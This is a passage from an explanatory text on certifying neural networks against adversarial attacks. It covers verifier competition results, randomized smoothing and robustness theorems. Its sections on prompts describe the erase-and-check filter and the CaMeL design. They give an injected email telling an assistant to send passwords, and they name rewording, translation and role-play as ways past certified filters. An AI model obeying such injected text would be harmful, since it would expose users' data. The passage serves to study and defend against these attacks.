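In July 2026 the competition's organisers presented results for 13 verifiers on 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. A verifier earned 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark got 100.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 and settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 and had no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write it over two months. PyRAT came third with 1,814.

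The 94% depends a lot on which problems people submitted. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and took no more than about two minutes on each problem. Some of these problems took days when researchers first posed them. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs.

α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. It did worse on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. At a budget of 1/255 it proved 123 of 200 properties, although the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest ones.

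Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result deserves little trust, because the benchmark's designers had also removed the pictures for which they could find adversarial examples, and the competition penalises a false proof only if somebody produces a counterexample. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another entrant, SobolBox, declares a property proved when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its designer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them.

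### The price of a provable network

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained networks specifically for verification. The training method combines the loss under attack with a loss based on interval bounds, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
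|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier left enough of its pictures undecided that a faster verifier could put it ahead.

At 8/255, a faster verifier would hardly help, because certified accuracy would reach only 36.8% even if every undecided picture were robust. The problem is the network, which classifies just 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, fewer than the best adversarially trained network gets right under attack. Keeping the intervals narrow seems to leave the network much less able to tell pictures apart.

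The 35% and 74% figures come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't mean that attackers will eventually reduce the 74% to 35%. The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network could be close to 74%, but nobody can prove it.

### Networks whose scores change slowly

Instead of analysing a finished network, a designer can build one whose scores are unable to change quickly. The Lipschitz constant L is the limit on that speed. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of class scores moves by at most L × r. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 × L × r, so if the top score leads the next by a margin M,

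certified L2 radius = M / (√2 × L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the radius is 0.141, or 36/255, a common test radius for these networks. Computing it takes one run of the network and no search.

Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, which is usually bounded by multiplying the constants of the layers. If each of twenty layers can double a distance, the product is over a million and the certified radius is practically zero. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A penalty during training keeps the weights roughly orthogonal, a suitable formula can turn any set of numbers into an orthogonal matrix, and some newer methods step directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Training must also reward wide margins, or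 the certificates will be valid only within a tiny radius.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks of up to two billion parameters by stepping directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. On CIFAR-10, a 512-million-parameter network trained partly on synthetic images had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

These figures look far better than 35%, but they are for a far smaller budget. An L2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, which can move the picture about twelve times as far.

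Scaling up the network seems to help. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at around 32 to 64 layers.

Because these certificates take so little computation, a system can compute one for every picture it receives. Suppose the certified radius around a received picture is 0.2. If an attacker changed the picture by less than 0.2, the original lies within that radius, so the model must give it the same label. The system could refuse pictures with smaller radii. Certifying each picture as it arrives partly answers the objection that a certificate covers only inputs somebody has already checked, though the model's label for the original may still be wrong.

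The method is hard to apply to language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Designers can replace attention with versions that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A vote over noisy copies

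Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without using the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. They make many copies of the picture, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and return the label that f gives most often. The certificate applies to this vote, and f itself may remain as fragile as before.

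The certified radius follows from asking how badly an unknown f could behave.

1. Suppose f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. An attacker moves the picture by a distance r in some direction. The noisy copies now centre on the new picture, and A wins as long as it still gets more than half of them.
2. Since p is all we know about f, we have to assume the worst f that fits. It would make its mistakes on the copies that become relatively more common after the move, which are those furthest along the attacker's direction. So the worst f answers A up to a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and something else beyond it.
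3. Along any one direction, the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A to get a share p of the copies, the boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a share p of the bell curve below it.
4. The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by r. A still gets more than half the copies as long as the centre hasn't reached the boundary.

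The certified L2 radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and pixel values from 0 to 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.16. This radius covers an attacker who changes one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. But a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. An attacker who changes all the values equally can therefore move each by only 1.16/388, or about 0.8/255, before leaving the certified radius.

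On ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 still compares well with the much newer LipNeXt.

| Method | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (2019) | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 | 41% | 22% |

The certified figures for smoothing come from 500 pictures, so they could easily be off by a few points, but not enough to close the gap at radius 1. Smoothing can use an ordinary, flexible network if it has been trained to recognise noisy pictures. LipNeXt's advantages are that its certificates are certain and need only one run.

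### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. For each picture, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on the hardware of the time.

Classifying a picture without a certificate is much faster. A vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this, even within the certified radius, by changing a picture so that the vote is nearly even.

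The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the most we can conclude with 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). A hundred unanimous copies are enough for a radius of 1.5σ, but a radius of 3.8σ takes about 100,000.

### The dimension barrier

Smoothing needs an L2 radius of about 6.1 to certify the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value on a 224 × 224 picture. With p = 0.99, σ would have to be 2.6, so the noise would typically be more than twice the whole range from black to white. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, σ would have to be 1.6, which would still leave hardly anything of the picture.

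Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. For any change longer than R, there is some classifier with the same vote shares that the change would fool. So if every value in a picture with d values can change, the guarantee covers changes of at most R/√d to each. Getting past this limit requires knowing something else about the classifier or using a different kind of noise. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise must also grow roughly with √d to guarantee a fixed L-infinity budget for every possible classifier.

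Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. If a picture grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, sixteen new pixels replace each old one. Averaging sixteen noisy pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a classifier could tolerate a σ four times as large. R and √d then both grow fourfold, so the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. Higher resolution therefore needn't make smoothing weaker, but the barrier still applies.

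### Certificates for prompts

Text has no pixels to add noise to, but a certificate can use a budget counted in tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes a method called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
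2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and continue up to d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the filter flags the original harmful request, the attack must fail, because one of the shortened versions is exactly that request. This holds whichever tokens the attacker added, so the filter itself doesn't need to be robust.

The paper covers three increasingly strong kinds of attacker, and the number of checks grows quickly as the attacker gains freedom. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 tokens added at the end, the method needs 21 checks. If the attacker can insert those 20 tokens as a block anywhere, it needs 1,811. If the attacker can scatter just three tokens through the prompt, it needs 166,751. The main limitation the paper reports is running time.

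More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The real figure would be lower because the shortened versions overlap heavily, but in the paper's experiments, accuracy on safe prompts still fell as the erase length grew, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

The certificate covers only requests that the filter already catches, with at most d tokens added. An attacker can easily go outside these limits by rewriting the request instead of adding to it, for example by translating it, framing it as role-play or disguising the question as something else. Skilled human attackers rely on such tricks, so the certificate mainly helps against automated attacks that append strange strings of characters.

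One benchmark in the 2026 competition is meant to test robustness to rewording. Its designers converted each sentence into 30 numbers, did the same for many reworded versions, and took the smallest box containing all the results. They then asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

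### Designs that don't trust the model

A different approach is to assume that injected text will fool the model and to limit what can happen next. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Nasr and colleagues left this family of defences out of their tests.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an invoice in their inbox and forward it to their accountant.

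1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: search the inbox, pick out the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the message. This model never sees the emails.
2. A second model reads the emails to pick out the invoice. It has no access to tools and can only return a piece of data.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
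4. Before every action, the interpreter checks these records against fixed rules.

An email might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The second model may well follow it, but it can only return the wrong data to a program that has no step for sending passwords. If it returns a confidential document instead of the invoice, the rules can stop the interpreter from sending the document to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

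CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't add an action to the program or send data where the rules forbid it. This holds however the text is worded and doesn't require the model to resist the attack, but the interpreter and the rules must be correct. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested reduced an agent's usefulness far more.

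*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers how companies could use the design and contrasts it with sandboxing, which limits the kinds of system access a program has. A sandbox that allows email also lets an injected instruction send out confidential data by email, while CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python. Features such as exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong, make it hard to work out in advance where information can flow. An attacker might learn something private just from whether the program stopped.

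Injected text can still corrupt an answer without triggering a forbidden action. If a web page contains lies, a summary of it may repeat them. Somebody also has to write the rules. Loose rules permit harmful actions, and strict ones may require the user's approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

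### The convex relaxation barrier

The small network at the start of this section also illustrates a limit on fast verifiers. The true minimum was 0.4, but the best bound that straight lines could give was −0.1. The smallest convex shape (one without dents) around a ReLU's bent graph is a triangle, and no method that encloses each neuron in its own triangle can give a better bound than −0.1 for this network.

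In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that methods based on this kind of convex relaxation could achieve on larger networks. These bounds hardly narrowed the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so better algorithms for the same relaxation would not have helped much.

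Some methods avoid the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) encloses each neuron together with its separate inputs, instead of only with their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method within the barrier. This doesn't help the small network, because each of its neurons has only one input. Treating the two neurons jointly does help, because h₁ is always twice h₂, so the score is h₂ + 0.4.

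But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even joint relaxations can't be exact for every ReLU network. They become exact if the verifier adds suitable extra neurons or divides the inputs into regions. Branch and bound also divides the problem, so the result limits what a verifier can prove quickly, but a long enough search can still overcome that limit.

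### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. The network that runs on a real machine therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof, and its output can vary with the hardware or the order of the additions. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such differences to find adversarial pictures for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. They looked for pictures that the verifier had only just accepted, where a tiny rounding error could change the label.

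For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on rounding. A counterexample must now stay exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another verifier's proof. The organisers concede that results in cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the machine. A verifier can also account for rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

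Programming errors are probably a more common problem. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. In the long term, the organisers aim to make every verifier output its proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

### Outside the threat model

A proof of robustness to small pixel changes does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. Certificates around test pictures also do not rule out a planted backdoor that responds to very different inputs.

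Verifiers can handle more realistic changes, but often only tiny ones. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a robot's camera moves slightly while the robot identifies an object. Typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a 4,000th of a degree sideways. A robot that rolls forward by one centimetre moves a thousand times further than that. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real view, because the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately within the range it takes during the movement.

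## Is robustness impossible in principle?

No known theorem rules out a robust image classifier. Some theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain kinds of data, but real images don't seem to be among them. Others show that robustness can reduce accuracy or require more training data or a larger network, and these effects are sometimes large.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

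In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from its random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

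Their theorem applies to any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function that also gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/55.4, or about 0.04. Two random points on such a sphere are about 1.41 apart.

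The proof looks for the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from everything else.

1. For an error region of a given size, the best shape is a cap, the part of the sphere within some distance of a pole. This is the counterpart of the fact that a disc has the shortest border of any flat shape with the same area.
2. On a sphere in many dimensions, each coordinate of a random point nearly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. Almost all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever pole we choose.
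3. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.042.
4. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about 0.042 from the cap. With twice that budget, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of the sphere.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every "concentrated" space, meaning one in which any set with at least half the probability is close to nearly all points. In such a space, at least half the points must be near an error. Otherwise, more than half would be far from the errors, and a set that large would have to be close to them, which is a contradiction. The half near an error is also close to almost every point, so almost every point is near an error. For some of these spaces, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can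 also find the errors efficiently.

None of this depends on the network, so a better architecture can help only by making fewer mistakes. This is possible on the two spheres, where a simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues designed for the task learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples.

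### From spheres to pictures

Pixel values between 0 and 1 put pictures in a cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used a similar inequality for the cube. If errors fill a share μ of its volume, the share of points within a distance ε of an error is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + √(2π) × ε )

for both L2 and L-infinity distance. With μ at 1%, an L2 budget of 0.93 reaches half the cube, although opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube are 55 apart. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets achieve less. An L2 budget of 0.5 reaches 14% of the cube, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 reaches only 1.2%. Shafahi and colleagues note that a much stronger L-infinity result is impossible, because some regions really do expand this slowly.

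The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of untouched pictures and 26% of attacked ones. If pictures were uniformly random points in the cube, the inequality would guarantee only that attacks could raise the error rate to at least 7.3%. The theorem alone doesn't come close to explaining the vulnerability, though the comparison isn't conclusive because real pictures might be more concentrated than random points.

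Shafahi and colleagues' main theorem needs no errors at all. It assumes that each class is spread out, with a probability density at most U times that of the uniform distribution. For any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half the cube, a random picture is then misclassified, or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

This holds even for a perfect classifier, because classes that fill so much of the cube have to lie close together. But the theorem's guarantee weakens as U grows. If the pictures of one class used only half the range of every value, U would be at least 2 to the power of 3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly correlated, which also makes U enormous.

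An experiment by the same group suggests that image complexity affects robustness more than the number of dimensions does. They enlarged handwritten digits to 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, about as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture. Classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were far more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because every task has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

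Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator produces the pictures from d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If moving those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most L, then for any classifier that puts at most half the pictures in any one class, a change of at most 2L is enough to change the label of more than 80% of pictures. After scaling, a typical picture has length √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 20% of that length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000. Two accurate classifiers must also be vulnerable to many of the same changes, which would help explain why attacks built on one model work on another.

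A more recent theorem is about the network rather than the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, though this may not hold after training.

### How concentrated are real pictures?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of the problem concentration could explain. They searched real datasets for an error region that contains a realistic share of the pictures, with as few others as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. If such a region exists, concentration can't force a classifier with that error rate to be more vulnerable than one that errs only in that region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*,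 Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) repeated the search with simpler regions, each covering everything on one side of a flat boundary.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Region found in 2019, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Region found in 2019, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Region found in 2021 | 5.2% | 6.3% |

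On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, the 2019 search suggested that adversarial training was already close to the limit, because the search's best region grew from 1.4% to 8.3% while the trained network's error rose from 1.2% to 10.7%. But the 2021 search found a region that grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, so most of the apparent limit came from the weakness of the earlier search. The newer method also came close to the known answer on artificial bell-curve data, finding an expansion of 84.18% when the smallest possible was 84.13%.

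The theorem does not apply to real pictures because they vary much more in some directions than in others, while a sphere is the same in all directions. Errors can therefore lie far out along a direction of high variation, a long way from most pictures. Gilmer and colleagues had already found such a region for handwritten digits. It contained 1% of the digits and was at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the rest, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

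No real classifier would make its mistakes there, though. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that these searches ignore the labels. A picture at the far end of a long direction may be an obvious cat, and learned classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous pictures instead. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with labels from many people per picture, and scored each picture's uncertainty as

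1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

They then accepted only error regions whose average uncertainty was at least 0.17, roughly that of the mistakes made by leading robust classifiers. At an 8% error rate, the best region they found would allow about 82% robust accuracy, compared with 90% when they ignored labels. The best network of the time reached 66%, and the record has since risen to 74%.

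It seems too pessimistic to describe 82% as about the most one can hope for, as Zhang and Evans do. Their search could have missed a better region, as the 2019 search did, and a more accurate classifier would have a higher limit. The 0.17 requirement is also based on the mistakes of existing classifiers, and a future one might make different mistakes.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) argues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is "localized", which means roughly that most of its pictures occupy a tiny part of the input space. Localization breaks the assumptions of the impossibility theorems, but it guarantees robustness only if the classes are also well separated. Localization alone therefore doesn't settle whether a robust classifier exists.

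The concentration argument is more secure for noisy pictures, because the tester chooses the noise and so knows its distribution. Suppose we add bell-curve noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every value of a picture, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. An inequality explained in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) then implies that at least half the copies lie within an L2 distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, of an error. This requires no assumption about natural pictures. So a classifier that fails even occasionally under such noise must have adversarial examples near many of the noisy copies.

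### When accuracy depends on fragile evidence

The conflict between accuracy and robustness doesn't need concentration. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

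x₂, x₃, … = η × y + noise with standard deviation 1

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The sign of the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

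A cleverer combination of features doesn't help. Consider any classifier with 99% accuracy. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs. The classifier can be wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must be right on at least four-fifths of the misleading ones, where it has to follow the weak features against the strong one. Now take an input whose strong feature is right and let the attacker reverse the weak features. The result looks exactly like a misleading input with the opposite label, so the classifier gives the opposite label at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the ordinary error rate is at most δ and the strong feature is right with probability p,

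robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data wouldn't remove the conflict, because it comes from the distribution.

Photographs may not resemble this task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled pictures in four image datasets and found it well above typical attack budgets. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the separation as three to seven times the usual budget.

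If pictures from different classes are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. It could assign each input to the class with the nearest possible picture. An attacker who moves a picture by the full budget leaves it within one budget of its own class and more than one budget from every other, so the classifier still chooses the correct class.

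The proof requires all possible pictures of the two classes to be separated, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. A limited sample of points in thousands of dimensions will usually be far apart even if the classes touch, as the random points on Gilmer and colleagues' sphere were. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so changes within the 8/255 limit sometimes seem to reach the edge of the class. Building the ideal classifier would also require knowing every possible picture of each class, which no training set can supply.

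A related method uses the distances to calculate a minimum error for any classifier. Suppose pictures of cats can be paired with pictures of dogs so that the distance within each pair is at most twice the attacker's budget. The attacker can then move both pictures to the point halfway between them, where the classifier must get one of them wrong. If 10% of each class can be paired, the error is at least 5%. Finding the largest such pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues applied this idea to image datasets in 2019. Prescott and colleagues report that the resulting minimum for L-infinity attacks is close to zero, as we should expect if almost no pictures in the sample can be paired. This minimum is calculated only from the sample, so it could understate the minimum for all possible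 pictures.

Theorists are still studying the conflict between accuracy and robustness in simpler settings. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026) examines whether the conflict is inherent when the data follow a bell curve, and how to learn robust classifiers efficiently.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A classifier can also be too robust. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues argued that training a model to be insensitive to every change within a budget can make it miss changes that alter the right answer, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it does so. Brightening all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.2 (on a scale of 0 to 1) changes the image by an L2 distance of 5.6 but leaves the digit the same. Turning a 3 into an 8 by adding 20 white pixels to close its gaps changes the image by only about 4.5. A model that is insensitive to every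 change up to 5.6 will classify the new 8 as a 3.

One reply is to use a smaller budget, but the right size differs from picture to picture. A clear photograph of a horse can be changed more than a blurry one and still be recognizable. A single budget for a whole dataset will therefore be too strict for some pictures or too lax for others.

The theorems use two definitions of adversarial examples, which affects how to read them. Mądry and colleagues, like Tsipras and colleagues, compare the model's answer for the altered input with the original label. Gilmer and colleagues compare it with the correct answer for the altered input, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples by definition. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the definitions agree whenever small changes to the input don't change the correct answer.

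In Tsipras and colleagues' task, once the attacker has reversed 10,000 weak features, the altered input is more likely to have come from the other class. A statistician who knew the distribution but not about the attack would therefore choose the other label. The theorem is valid, but the conflict it proves between accuracy and robustness may be partly a disagreement about whether that label or the original one should count as right. The theorem describes photographs well only if small changes can reverse most of the evidence for a label while leaving the object recognisable. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on wrongly labelled pictures suggest that such evidence exists, but not that accurate classification depends on it.

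### The price in data and network size

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used a simple data model to prove that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. For two bell-curve classes and L-infinity attacks, the extra factor grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022).

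A small calculation shows why robustness can require more training data. In this example, each input has 3,072 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. All the means change sign between the two classes. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights is right more than 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy falls to about 2% if an attacker can change every value by 0.5. With the average of ten examples as weights, accuracy under the same attack is above 99.9%. Weights from one example are noisy, and their errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary input. The attacker, however, pushes every value in the direction that hurts the classifier, so the effects of the errors add up.

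A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. If the simple model applied exactly and the factor were exactly √d, the training set would have to grow from 50,000 pictures to about 2.8 million. This is only a rough estimate, because photographs don't follow bell curves and the theorem doesn't fix the constant. The record-holding network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, so data on this scale is already available.

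The extra pictures don't all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's robust error into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, because it only compares the classifier's answers with each other. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and their method also improved adversarial training on digits and CIFAR-10. The large gains from unlabelled photographs on RobustBench fit this result. But more data doesn't always close the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen this gap, and finds that it can sometimes even make the robust model less accurate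 on those inputs.

Network size has a price of its own. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change, of at least roughly

√( n × d / p )

Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the input dimension. When the data are concentrated, a function that changes slowly is nearly constant over most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The chance that one function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is around exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to match all n labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

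For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion. Both figures could be far too high, because images don't vary freely in every dimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions. Using 20 for d reduces the CIFAR-10 figure to a million.

The law sets a minimum number of parameters, but reaching it doesn't make a network robust. Some of the networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' study had more than 154 million parameters and were still far from perfect. The law also applies only when a network fits its training labels more closely than their noise should allow, so a network can avoid the bound if it doesn't memorise the noise or if its labels have none.

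Researchers have been removing the other assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that parameters are limited in size, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) drops that assumption for small networks. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that classifiers, which output a label instead of a number, also need extra parameters to be stable. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026) covers a broad family of distributions that includes bell curves and uniform distributions on a cube. These results extend the need for extra parameters to more settings, but none of them shows that robustness is impossible.

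### Do people prove that it can be done?

People recognise objects despite small changes to the pixels, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Human robustness would also be evidence that some of the impossibility theorems don't apply to natural pictures. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their result applies to any classifier, including a person. If a smooth generator with many random inputs described natural pictures well, tiny changes would fool people too. So if people really are robust, natural pictures don't come from such a generator, and the theorem doesn't cover those pictures.

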